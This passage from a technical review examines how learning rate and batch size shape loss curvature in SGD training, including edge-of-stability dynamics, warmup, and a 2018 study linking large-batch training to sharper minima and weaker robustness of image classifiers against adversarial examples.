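where tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. If two runs both settle at an average loss of 0.01, one with η/B = 0.002 must be at a minimum with trace 20, and one with η/B = 0.0002 at a minimum with trace 200. The formula relates noise and curvature in runs that reach the same loss. It does not show that noise moves the weights from a sharp minimum to a flat one. For that, Jastrzębski and colleagues analysed a simpler case with equal noise in all directions and unlimited time, where more noise makes the width of a minimum count for more and its depth for less. They acknowledged that the assumptions were too restrictive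 to apply directly to real training.

The assumption C = H also matters. In *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, Luo and Wang (2020) compared several proposed formulas numerically. Their results supported a four-factor relationship, which includes the learning rate and the batch size and treats the Hessian and the gradient covariance as separate factors. They warned that the three-factor relationship may not hold outside the special case Jastrzębski and colleagues considered.

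### Tests of the ratio

Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. They kept the networks that reached about 100% training accuracy. Networks trained with a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) had a lower top Hessian eigenvalue and higher validation accuracy, and networks trained at the same ratio had similar accuracy.

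These networks used batch normalization, so the size of the weights affects the measured curvature here too. In a normalized layer the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, so each gradient step lengthens the vector, increasing its squared length in proportion to η². A high learning rate can therefore lower the Hessian eigenvalues just by producing larger weights. The accuracy results do not have this problem.

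In another experiment, they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with schedules that vary the noise. A constant learning rate, tuned in advance, gave a top eigenvalue of 19.5 and a test accuracy of 88.2%. Alternating the learning rate between a low and a high value gave 11.0 and 90.2%, and alternating the batch size instead gave 9.0 and 90.2%. Since cycling either the learning rate or the batch size produced the same accuracy gain, the benefit seems to come from changes in the noise.

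Jastrzębski and colleagues also raised the batch size from 50 for two networks trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the training curves under different rules for scaling the learning rate. Scaling it linearly with the batch size matched the small-batch curve better than scaling it with the square root. The curves stopped matching when the learning rate and batch size both became large, and this happened sooner with a smaller training set. The team had expected this, because large steps no longer follow the differential equation and the statistical approximations fail when a batch is a large share of the data.

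Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reached a similar result independently and added that there is a best amount of noise. They define the noise scale as

η(N/B − 1) ≈ ηN/B,

which becomes ηN/(B(1 − m)) with momentum m. If some value of this scale gives the best test accuracy, the best batch size must be proportional to the learning rate, to the size of the training set and to 1/(1 − m).

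Smith and Le checked this on a network with one layer of 800 hidden units, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. At a fixed learning rate, test accuracy rose with the batch size, peaked and then fell, and batches smaller than about 10 did not train at all. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. It was also proportional to the size of the training set above about 20,000 images, and it increased with momentum as predicted. Above a learning rate of about 3, the best achievable accuracy fell rapidly, which they attributed to steps too large for the differential equation to hold. The network was very small by practical standards, and adding a penalty on large weights considerably reduced the accuracy gap between small-batch and full-batch training.

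Smith and Le also proposed an answer to the rescaling objection. They judged a minimum by its Bayesian evidence, the probability that the model assigns to the training labels when one averages over all weight settings. Near a minimum, its logarithm is approximately

−[ C₀ + ½ Σ ln(λᵢ/λ) ],

where C₀ is the training cost at the minimum, λᵢ are the Hessian eigenvalues and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. Rescaling the weights changes the eigenvalues, but describing the same model in the new weights also changes the penalty, so the ratios stay the same. Smith and Le could compute the evidence only for a simple linear model, since the Hessian of a deep network has too many eigenvalues.

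The best amount of noise for test accuracy does not depend much on how long training lasts. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) searched over learning rates for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 64. When the number of epochs increased 128-fold, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, but the one that gave the highest test accuracy only halved. Long training with small steps fits the training data better, but test accuracy still benefits from noise early in training.

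### The square-root rule, ghost batches and longer training

Elad Hoffer, Itay Hubara and Daniel Soudry proposed a square-root rule in *Train longer, generalize better*. It keeps the covariance of the noise in each update constant as the batch size B grows. This covariance is proportional to η²/B, so the learning rate η must grow with √B. Going from a batch size of 256 to 8,192 multiplies the learning rate by about 5.7 under this rule and by 32 under the linear rule.

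As the batch grows, the square-root rule keeps the noise in each update constant, but an epoch has fewer updates, so less noise accumulates per epoch. The linear rule makes each update noisier, which keeps the accumulated noise per epoch constant. The linear rule therefore suits training for a fixed number of epochs, and the square-root rule suits a fixed number of updates. The square-root rule also lengthens the systematic part of each step, but Hoffer and colleagues found this part to be orders of magnitude smaller than the random part.

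They also observed that the weights' distance from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of updates. If flat minima lie far from the start, a run needs many updates at a high learning rate to reach one, and a large-batch run with the usual number of epochs makes too few. To fix this, they lengthened the whole schedule so that the large-batch run made as many updates as the small-batch one.

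Their other change was ghost batch normalization, which splits the large batch into small groups, here of 128 images, and computes the means and variances within each group. Goyal and colleagues did something similar with 32 images per processor. The table gives the validation accuracy as Hoffer and colleagues added the changes one at a time. The small batch was 128, or 256 for the wide ResNet, and the large batch was 4,096.

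| Network and data | Small batch | Large batch | Square-root learning rate | Ghost batches added | Equal number of updates added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet44, CIFAR-10 | 92.83% | 86.10% | 89.30% | 90.50% | 93.07% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.50% | 93.03% |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.25% | 51.50% | 57.38% | 57.5% | 63.20% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.70% | 68.15% | 69.05% | 71.20% | 73.57% |

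Changing the learning rate alone recovered between a sixth and three fifths of the generalization gap. Training for as many updates as with the small batch closed it, or almost closed it, in every case. Hoffer and colleagues concluded that the gap comes from too few updates, not from the batch size itself. But with a batch 32 times larger, the same number of updates takes 32 times as many epochs and gradient computations.

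*A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) objects that such studies applied the new techniques only to the large-batch networks. Ghost batch normalization also improves networks trained with small batches, so a fair comparison would have used it for both. The paper also cites later experiments in which, beyond a certain batch size, even exponentially longer training could not recover small-batch accuracy. Comparisons that tune every setting at each batch size address the fairness objection more directly.

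Hoffer and colleagues found that linear scaling worked less well than their square-root rule on CIFAR-10, whereas Jastrzębski and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset. The batch size may explain part of the disagreement. A batch of 4,096 gives CIFAR-10 only about 12 updates per epoch, and linear scaling from a batch of 128 multiplies the learning rate by 32, which may have made the steps too large. On ImageNet, with the number of epochs fixed, the square-root rule was clearly worse than linear scaling, with an error of 26.22% compared with 23.74%.

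### The stability limit

The linear rule fails at large learning rates because gradient descent on the loss ½λw² is stable only while the curvature λ is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. When λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step moves w to the opposite side of the minimum and farther away from it.

With many weights, gradient descent along each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like a separate one-weight problem whose curvature is the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue therefore determines whether the whole run is stable. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic that has eigenvalues 20 and 1. A learning rate of 0.09 is stable for curvature up to about 22, so gradient descent converges. A learning rate of 0.11 is stable only up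 to about 18, so the weights diverge along the steep direction while they converge along the shallow one.

A learning rate of 0.01 allows curvature up to 200. With a batch 32 times larger, the linear rule raises the learning rate to 0.32, which allows only 6.25. With standard momentum, Cohen and colleagues give the limit as (2 + 2m)/η, which for m = 0.9 is 380 at the lower learning rate and about 12 at the higher one. For Nesterov momentum, a variant that Goyal and colleagues used, the limit is (2 + 2m)/((1 + 2m)η), or about 136 and 4.2.

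A neural network's loss is not quadratic, so training does not necessarily diverge after crossing the limit. Cohen and colleagues trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set for every step and so has no sampling noise. As long as the top eigenvalue was below 2/η, it tended to keep rising, which they call progressive sharpening. For a VGG network on CIFAR-10 trained with tiny steps, the eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6.

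In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the top eigenvalue climbed to 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, and after about 215 steps the training loss spiked. The loss then kept falling unevenly instead of diverging, and the top eigenvalue stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through another run, the top eigenvalue immediately began rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

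The pattern held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks with and without batch normalization, and a language model. With cross-entropy, the eigenvalue often drops at the end of training because the loss flattens once the network classifies its training examples with high confidence. Training can stay below the limit throughout, but for the VGG network this would take a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16.

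Cohen and colleagues could not explain why curvature rises or how training avoids diverging. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) constructed a simple function with the same behaviour in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*. They proved, for a large region around its minima, why gradient descent ends with a top eigenvalue just below 2/η. Neither paper claims that the flatter solutions classify new data better, and Cohen and colleagues explicitly make no claim that the top eigenvalue is connected to generalisation.

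### Stability with minibatches

The precise 2/η result applies only to full batches. Cohen and colleagues report that under minibatch SGD the top eigenvalue does not always settle at a fixed value, and that nobody could predict its level from the learning rate and batch size. Large learning rates and small batches both keep it lower, so it is often well below 2/η when the batch is small.

A one-weight model shows why a small batch can have this effect. Let each example i have the loss ½aᵢw², so that all examples share the minimum at w = 0 but differ in curvature, with mean a and variance s². The average curvature over a batch has mean a and variance s²/B. A step multiplies the weight by 1 minus η times this average, so it multiplies w² on average by

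(1 − ηa)² + η²s²/B.

The weight shrinks on average only if this is below 1, which simplifies to

ηa + (η/B) · (s²/a) < 2.

With a full batch, the second term disappears and the condition becomes a < 2/η. Smaller batches make the condition stricter. For η = 0.1, a = 10 and s = 30, the left-hand side is about 1.07 with a batch size of 128, which is below the limit of 2, so the minimum is stable. With a batch size of 5 it is 2.8, so the minimum is unstable and the weight moves away from it.

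Cohen and colleagues describe several proposed definitions of stability for SGD, including one from 2018 that also looks at average behaviour. They found no evidence that the conditions proposed for minibatches hold exactly throughout training, as the 2/η limit does for full batches. The one-weight condition is a guide to which way the effect goes, but real networks have many directions in weight space, and the losses on different examples have their minima at different weights.

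*A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2021) tested the limit on larger networks trained by minibatch SGD with momentum. These were image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Transformers, the standard design for language models, on translation and text prediction. Training succeeded only when it entered a region where the top eigenvalue was below about 2/η or fluctuated just above it. Runs that diverged left that region shortly beforehand.

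Initial curvature alone did not determine whether a network trained successfully. Some networks began above the limit, were briefly unstable and then trained normally in a flatter region. Others began below it but diverged because their curvature rose sharply in the first steps.

### Warmup and early curvature

Gilmer and colleagues explain warmup with the same limit. If the learning rate η is far above 2/λ₁, where λ₁ is the top eigenvalue, training diverges. If it is only slightly above, the weights oscillate until they reach a region with lower curvature. A learning rate that rises slowly stays slightly above the limit, which gradually moves the weights towards flatter regions. In their measurements, λ₁ stayed close to 2/η for much of the warmup, even when they changed the warmup's length.

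Gilmer and colleagues trained a wide residual network without batch normalization on CIFAR-10. At a learning rate of 0.1, where training is stable only if the top eigenvalue λ₁ is at most 20, the network diverged within three steps. When they raised the rate gradually to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, λ₁ fell as the rate rose and training succeeded. MetaInit, which initializes the network in a flat region, also allowed training at 0.1 without warmup. Warmup matched the accuracy of several such initialization methods.

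This also explains why constant warmup failed on ImageNet. The jump from 0.1 to 3.2 lowers the curvature limit 2/η from 20 to 0.625 in a single step, and nothing has yet pushed the weights into a region that flat. A gradual ramp lowers the limit by small amounts. Warmup helps less when curvature is already low, and it made no difference to the standard ResNet-50 that Gilmer and colleagues trained, at the learning rates they tried. Warmup can also be too short. Some of their translation models diverged even with 4,000 warmup steps.

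Later work adds detail to this explanation. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) finds that with a longer warmup, training first crosses the stability limit later and at a lower learning rate, so the resulting instability is milder. If the rate rises too fast, the loss increases. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, instead assume that the curvature at any point is at most a linear function of how far the loss is above its minimum. A network's loss is highest at the start, so its curvature may be too, and the safe learning rate grows as the loss falls. They proved that raising the rate this way converges faster than keeping it fixed, and in experiments on language and image models it matched a tuned linear warmup.

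These mechanisms are compatible, since curvature can fall both because the loss falls and because instability drives the weights out of steep regions. In large language models, however, *Taming Curvature* (2026) reports that unmodified Transformers became unstable, with rapidly growing curvature, as the peak learning rate rose, while networks whose design kept curvature low early in training stayed stable.

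### Where the two accounts differ

Under both the noise account and the stability account, a higher learning rate leads to flatter minima, but the two differ on what happens when the batch becomes very large. The table applies the linear rule to a run that starts with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 256.

| Batch size | Learning rate | η/B | Curvature limit 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.00004 | 200 |
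| 8,192 | 0.32 | 0.00004 | 6.25 |
| 65,536 | 2.56 | 0.00004 | 0.78 |

Under the noise account, curvature and accuracy should stay the same from row to row because the noise does not change. Under the stability account, the permitted curvature is inversely proportional to the batch size, so training must find flatter and flatter regions or diverge. If the learning rate stays at 0.01 instead, the noise falls 256-fold between the first and last rows. The noise account then implies less and less pressure towards flat minima, while the stability account implies that curvature can rise only to about 200, however large the batch.

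The one-weight condition contains both effects. The term (η/B) · (s²/a) depends only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, and it dominates when batches are small. The term ηa depends on the learning rate alone. Linear scaling by a factor of k keeps the ratio term constant and multiplies ηa by k, so the rule works until ηa becomes large. With a = 10, s = 30, and a learning rate of 0.01 at a batch size of 1, the left-hand side is 1.0. Scaling the learning rate and batch size by 8 raises it to 1.7, and training is still stable. Scaling them by 16 raises it to 2.5, and training becomes unstable.

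Keeping η/B constant preserved accuracy on ImageNet up to a batch size of 8,192. When Goyal and colleagues repeated the comparison with about five times as many training images, accuracy began to fall at nearly the same batch size. This suggests that the limit is on the learning rate rather than on the batch's share of the dataset, because a batch of 8,192 was a much smaller share of the larger dataset. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that scaling failed earlier with less data, but their training sets were far smaller, so each batch was a large part of them. Gilmer and colleagues add that high curvature can make a network scale poorly to large batches, and that methods that lower curvature can greatly improve its scaling.

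The accounts differ most for a full batch, where there is no noise. The differential equation then describes a single smooth path, and the learning rate only sets how fast training moves along it. Cohen and colleagues found that, for many of their networks, gradient descent followed the same path at every learning rate until the top eigenvalue reached 2/η. After that the runs took different paths, and the learning rate determined the curvature even without noise.

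Comparing batch sizes at one learning rate tests something different from comparing them with η/B held constant. The difference also matters for robustness, which later researchers measured with the ratio fixed. At a single learning rate, the noise and stability accounts both predict higher curvature with large batches. With linear scaling, the noise account predicts equal curvature, while the stability account implies that very large batches must either end in flatter regions than small ones or fail to train.

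## The 2018 Hessian study that tied large batches to adversarial vulnerability

Yao and colleagues presented the study in December 2018 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. They compared batch sizes at a single starting learning rate. They computed eigenvalues of the Hessian rather than a sharpness score like that of Keskar and colleagues, then attacked the same networks with adversarial examples.

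### Networks, data and stopping rule

The study used five networks, all with ReLU units:

- M1, for the handwritten digits of MNIST, has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 500 units.
- C1, for CIFAR-10, has two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Batch normalization and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, follow each convolution.
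- C2, also for CIFAR-10, has four convolutional layers with batch normalization and two fully connected layers.
- C3 is C2 without the batch normalization.
- CR, for CIFAR-100, is ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers.

Yao and colleagues used M1, C1, C2 and CR to compare batch sizes, and M1 and C3 to study adversarial training. In the batch-size comparison, all runs had the same starting learning rate and momentum, used no weight decay, and continued until the training loss reached 0.001 or lower (0.02 for CIFAR-100). The researchers repeated every experiment at least three times and found the results consistent, but in their tables they report one value per setting and no measure of spread.

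Because of the stopping rule, every network in the comparison classified at least 99.9% of its training images correctly. A poorer fit to the training data after fewer updates therefore can't explain the large-batch results.

### The small CIFAR-10 network

The results for C1 cover the widest range of batch sizes. The weight curvature in the table is the curvature of the training loss, and the last three columns give test accuracy under FGSM. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.02 is about 5/255.

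| Batch size | η/B relative to batch 16 | Clean accuracy | Weight curvature | FGSM, ε = 0.005 | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | FGSM, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 77.7% | 0.64 | 52.7% | 42.7% | 30.4% |
| 32 | 1/2 | 76.8% | 0.97 | 52.9% | 43.3% | 31.2% |
| 64 | 1/4 | 77.3% | 0.77 | 54.1% | 44.8% | 32.6% |
| 128 | 1/8 | 78.8% | 1.33 | 50.6% | 39.1% | 25.2% |
| 256 | 1/16 | 78.5% | 3.34 | 47.4% | 34.9% | 20.0% |
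| 512 | 1/32 | 79.3% | 16.88 | 43.4% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| 1,024 | 1/64 | 78.5% | 51.67 | 35.8% | 21.6% | 8.4% |
| 2,048 | 1/128 | 77.3% | 80.18 | 29.4% | 16.3% | 3.8% |

From the smallest batch size to the largest, weight curvature rose 125-fold and robust accuracy at ε = 0.02 fell eightfold. Clean accuracy stayed between 76.8% and 79.3%, peaking at a batch size of 512. The large-batch accuracy gap hardly exists for this network at these sizes, so it does not explain the drop in robustness. Robustness also fell on training images as batch size grew. The networks classified all of these images correctly without an attack, but accuracy at ε = 0.02 dropped from 48.1% to 4.1%.

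The trend appears only at batch sizes above 64. Between 16 and 64, weight curvature stays below 1 and robust accuracy rises slightly. The network trained with a batch size of 16 has the lowest curvature but is slightly less robust than those trained with 32 and 64.

All of the top 20 eigenvalues were larger for the large batches. Plots of the loss along the dominant eigenvector, and over the plane of the top two, showed that the difference in curvature extended beyond the small region where eigenvalues describe the loss. The Hessian of the loss on test images had much larger eigenvalues than that of the training loss. This gap between test and training is expected, because the network gets more than a fifth of the test images wrong, and the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat only for images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. The top eigenvalue on test images was 33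 at a batch size of 16 and 3,769 at 2,048.

### The deeper network, MNIST and CIFAR-100

The same pattern appeared on the other networks. The table gives FGSM accuracy at ε = 0.02 for C2 and at ε = 0.2 for M1, whose black-and-white digits tolerate larger changes.

| Network and data | Batch size | Clean accuracy | Weight curvature | FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2, CIFAR-10 | 256 | 79.2% | 0.62 | 38% |
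| C2, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 80.4% | 0.75 | 25% |
| C2, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 79.6% | 2.36 | 22% |
| C2, CIFAR-10 | 2,048 | 79.0% | 4.30 | 16% |
| M1, MNIST | 64 | 99.2% | 0.49 | 53% |
| M1, MNIST | 128 | 99.2% | 1.44 | 51% |
| M1, MNIST | 256 | 99.0% | 2.71 | 46% |
| M1, MNIST | 512 | 99.0% | 5.84 | 42% |
| M1, MNIST | 1,024 | 99.1% | 21.24 | 33% |
| M1, MNIST | 2,048 | 99.0% | 44.30 | 19% |

The size of the effect on MNIST depends heavily on ε. Between the smallest and largest batches, accuracy fell from 85% to 73% at ε = 0.1, but only from 96% to 94% at ε = 0.05.

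In both networks, curvature and robust accuracy move in opposite directions at every step, but not in proportion. When the batch size of C2 went from 256 to 512, curvature rose by a fifth and robust accuracy dropped 13 points. From 512 to 1,024, curvature tripled and robust accuracy dropped three points.

Comparing C1 and C2 hints that curvature matters apart from batch size. At a batch size of 2,048, C2 had a weight curvature of 4.3 and a robust accuracy of 16%, while C1 had a curvature of 80 and an accuracy of 3.8%. At a batch size of 256, C1 had a curvature of 3.3 and an accuracy of 20%, both close to C2's values at a batch size eight times larger. The evidence is weak because it comes from only two networks, and weight curvature is hard to compare between designs whose weights differ in size and number.

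On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 trained with a batch size of 64 had a weight curvature of 0.022, a clean accuracy of 70.8% and an FGSM accuracy of 34.5% at ε = 0.02. Curvature again rose and robust accuracy fell with larger batches, but the rows for batch sizes of 256 and 512 are nearly identical. This is surprising because doubling the batch size from 256 to 512 raised curvature fivefold in C1 and twofold in M1. The match may be a coincidence or an error in the table, but either way the two rows are best counted as one.

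One NeurIPS reviewer of Yao and colleagues' paper considered MNIST and CIFAR-10 too small and asked for a dataset with more than 100,000 examples. The published version includes CIFAR-100, but that has 50,000 training images, the same as CIFAR-10. A batch of 2,048 is about 4% of either training set, whereas the batch of 8,192 that worked on ImageNet was 0.6% of its training set.

### Could something other than flatness lower the eigenvalues?

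The stopping rule requires a loss of 0.001 or lower, so the final loss may differ between runs, and cross-entropy curvature depends on the loss. With two classes, let m be the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and its second derivative with respect to m is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. When the loss is small, this derivative is about equal to it, so a run that ends at a loss of 0.0001 instead of 0.001 would have roughly a tenth of the curvature from the lower loss alone.

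The tables allow a rough check, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the input shrinks with the loss in the same way. For C1, the average norm of this gradient on training images was 0.05 at a batch size of 16 and 0.06 at 2,048, so the final losses were probably similar and the 125-fold rise in curvature has some other cause. For M1, the norm rose from 0.007 to 0.075, so differences in final loss might explain a factor of about ten in the 90-fold rise in curvature.

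Weight size is the other possible explanation for the rise in curvature, because C1 and C2 contain batch normalization and the researchers trained them without weight decay. But M1 has no normalization, and its curvature rose almost as much as C1's. Smaller weights in normalized layers therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although the distribution of weight size across ReLU layers can still differ. Neither problem affects the FGSM results directly.

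### Large batches and saddle points

At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. A large-batch run has little noise to push it off such a point, so researchers had considered saddle points as a cause of the large-batch accuracy gap. To test this, Yao and colleagues tracked the gradient and the top eigenvalue during training. The top eigenvalue rose in the large-batch runs, and they concluded that these runs had ended in regions of high curvature rather than at saddle points.

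The final loss supports Yao and colleagues' claim that large-batch runs don't get stuck at saddle points more directly than the eigenvalues do. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, and the CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks in the comparison had reached 0.001 or lower, so escaping a saddle point could have reduced the loss very little. The 20 large positive eigenvalues don't rule out small negative ones among the rest. Yao and colleagues noted that the naturally trained MNIST network in their adversarial-training experiment had converged to a saddle point, even though it classified test digits well.

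### Why the input Hessian has no negative eigenvalues

The study's theorem on the input Hessian covers networks made of convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs. For these, the input Hessian is positive semidefinite (free of negative eigenvalues) at almost every input x. The proof takes four steps:

1. Around almost every x there is a small region in which no ReLU switches on or off, and there the vector of class scores s is a linear function of x plus a constant. Its matrix of first derivatives, J, is constant, and its second derivatives are zero.
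2. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, pⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ). Differentiating the cross-entropy loss twice with respect to the scores gives a matrix M with pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere.
3. Every row of M sums to zero, its diagonal entries are not negative and its other entries are not positive, which is enough to make M positive semidefinite. One can also see this from vᵀMv = Σ pⱼvⱼ² − (Σ pⱼvⱼ)². This is the variance of the numbers vⱼ when each occurs with probability pⱼ, and a variance is never negative.
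4. By the chain rule, the input Hessian is JᵀMJ, because the term with the second derivatives of s vanishes. For any direction u, uᵀJᵀMJu = (Ju)ᵀM(Ju) ≥ 0.

M has one row and one column per class, so at most 10 of the input Hessian's 3,072 eigenvalues are nonzero for a CIFAR-10 image.

Inside one linear region, then, the attacker is maximising a convex function, which has no saddle points where a gradient attack could get stuck. The theorem does not show that the loss is convex over the whole set of allowed perturbations, because the loss can bend sharply where a ReLU switches. For example, −ReLU(x) has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at x = 0, but it bends downwards there, so it is not convex. Yao and colleagues give a similar example. FGSM and PGD can still miss the worst perturbation when the allowed region contains many such bends.

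As stated, the theorem excludes batch normalization, so it covers M1 and C3 but not C1, C2 or the ResNet. The restriction matters less after training, when batch normalization uses stored means and variances and so only rescales and shifts its inputs. Max-pooling also keeps the scores piecewise linear, so the same argument applies.

A reviewer of the paper by Yao and colleagues said the theorem followed from a simple fact about the softmax. The reviewer's more serious objection was that a ReLU network can still classify by the highest score without the softmax, but its Hessian is then zero almost everywhere. The reviewer therefore suspected that the measured curvature described the softmax more than the network. The objection is correct for the input Hessian but not for the weight Hessian, because scores contain products of weights from different layers. The second derivative of θ₂θ₁x with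 respect to θ₁ and θ₂ is x, with or without a softmax. The researchers replied with further experiments on networks with smooth activation functions. The reviewer accepted these as some supporting evidence but asked for more of it in the main text.

### Input gradient and input curvature did not track robustness

Yao and colleagues measured how steep and how curved the loss was with respect to each input image, and found no relationship between either quantity and robust accuracy in any experiment. If weight curvature made networks vulnerable, one might expect the loss of a large-batch network to be steeper or more curved in its inputs too. They single out the comparison between batch sizes of 32 and 512 for C1, given here as averages over test images.

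| Quantity | Batch size 32 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight curvature (training loss) | 0.97 | 16.88 |
| Input curvature | 234.5 | 100.0 |
| Norm of the input gradient | 23.6 | 10.4 |
| FGSM accuracy, ε = 0.02 | 31.2% | 12.9% |

The network with the smaller input gradient and input curvature was far easier to fool. The mismatch between input curvature and robustness is even stronger in C2. When the batch size rose from 256 to 2,048, C2's average input curvature fell from 704 to 260 on test images and from 12.1 to 0.145 on training images, while its robust accuracy fell from 38% to 16%.

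Both quantities depend on how confident the network is, which helps explain the mismatch. In the two-class case, the input gradient of the loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of the margin m. An L∞ attack of size ε changes the margin by up to about εG, where G is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the margin's gradient, and it flips the label when εG exceeds m.

 

An attack needs ε of about 0.014 to flip the label of an image with m = 7 and G = 500, and 0.04 for an image with m = 2 and G = 50. The second image is almost three times as hard to attack, yet its loss gradient is 13 times larger because the network is less sure of it (1 − p is 0.12, against 0.0009). Averaging over a test set adds another problem, because most of the average gradient comes from misclassified images, where 1 − p is close to 1, and an attacker doesn't need to change those. Yao and colleagues suggested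 that the decision boundaries of large-batch networks are less stable, so that a small perturbation is enough to cross them, but they did not measure the distance to the boundary.

They also cautioned that their main result was a correlation, though it held in all the networks they tried. Weight curvature and robustness need not be related in general, as they showed with the least-squares example from the first section.

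### Adversarial training and weight curvature

In a separate set of experiments, Yao and colleagues fixed the batch size and changed the training examples. They first trained M1 and C3 on unperturbed examples for 100 epochs with momentum 0.9, starting at a learning rate of 0.01 and halving it every five epochs. They then trained on adversarial examples, again at a learning rate of 0.01, for five more epochs on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10.

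They did this with five attacks. FGSM and a ten-step version of it limit the largest change to any pixel. A third attack moves along the gradient itself and limits the Euclidean length of the change. The last two multiply the gradient by the inverse of the input Hessian before the step, one under each limit. The table gives results for C3 on CIFAR-10, with a row for each network and a column for each set of test images.

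| Trained against | Clean | FGSM | Ten-step FGSM | Gradient, Euclidean | Hessian, per pixel | Hessian, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (natural training) | 79.5% | 15.3% | 4.5% | 12.4% | 29.6% | 22.9% |
| FGSM | 71.8% | 63.1% | 63.4% | 57.7% | 66.0% | 62.4% |
| Ten-step FGSM | 71.1% | 63.3% | 63.9% | 58.3% | 66.0% | 62.7% |
| Gradient, Euclidean | 63.5% | 59.3% | 59.7% | 57.4% | 60.4% | 59.0% |
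| Hessian, per pixel | 74.3% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 38.5% | 62.8% | 55.8% |
| Hessian, Euclidean | 71.6% | 50.1% | 46.7% | 43.0% | 62.9% | 58.4% |

All five kinds of adversarial training raised accuracy on perturbed images and lowered it on clean ones. The Hessian-based attacks damaged the naturally trained network less than the gradient-based ones did. Yao and colleagues attribute this partly to the low rank of the input Hessian, which makes it hard to invert numerically, and partly to the fact that pushing an image towards the decision boundary works better than maximising the loss.

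Adversarial training also reduced the weight curvature. For every attack, it made the top 20 eigenvalues noticeably smaller, whether the researchers computed the Hessian on one image, on 320 or on the whole training set. Plots of the loss along the line between the original and the adversarially trained weights also showed that the loss was flatter near the adversarially trained weights. Keskar and colleagues had found that adversarial training barely changed the sharpness of their large-batch solutions, but they used a different measure and trained with very large batches.

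The learning rate complicates the interpretation. Nineteen halvings reduced it from 0.01 to about 0.00000002, so the weights hardly moved in the last part of natural training. The adversarial phase then raised the rate about 500,000-fold, and higher learning rates by themselves lead to flatter minima. Separating the effect of adversarial training from that of the learning rate would require a control network trained on clean images for the same extra epochs at the same learning rate. A reviewer of Yao and colleagues' paper asked a related question, whether random noise would work as well as adversarial perturbations, which take a lot of computation.

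Even if adversarial training lowers weight curvature, that does not show that lower curvature causes the added robustness. Training on perturbed images teaches the network to classify them, and the flatter minimum may be a side effect.

The table also overstates how robust the adversarially trained networks are. Yao and colleagues generated every set of perturbed test images using the naturally trained network, then tested all six networks on them. For the other five, these images amount to a transfer attack from a substitute trained on clean images, by far the weakest kind of attack in the results of Mądry and colleagues. The scores of around 63% for C3 are therefore upper limits, and probably loose ones.

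### FGSM as the main attack

In the comparison of batch sizes, the researchers attacked each network with FGSM using that network's own gradients. The results therefore don't depend on attacks transferring between networks, but a one-step attack can still overstate robustness. Yao and colleagues state that the ten-step version gave similar results, but in the first row of their CIFAR-10 table, FGSM left the naturally trained C3 with 15.3% accuracy and the ten-step attack left it with 4.5%. The two attacks did give very similar results on the adversarially trained networks, where both are transfer attacks.

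An 11-point gap matters when the difference to be explained is between 30.4% and 3.8%. If FGSM overstated the robustness of every C1 network by the same proportion, the ranking of batch sizes would stay the same, but if it overstated that of the small-batch networks more, part of the trend would be an artefact of the attack. The results at ε = 0.005 are the safest to rely on, because the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance and a single-step attack therefore loses less strength. At that ε, accuracy fell from 52.7% at a batch size of 16 to 29.4% at 2,048, which is still a large difference.

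### One learning rate for every batch size

With the learning rate fixed, raising the batch size from 16 to 2,048 divides η/B by 128 and cuts updates per epoch on CIFAR-10 from 3,125 to 25. Experiments by Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that the lower ratio alone would raise weight curvature. The stability limit did not restrict this rise. If the starting rate was 0.01, as in the adversarial-training experiments, and momentum was 0.9, the limit was 380, and even the largest-batch C1 network ended at 80.

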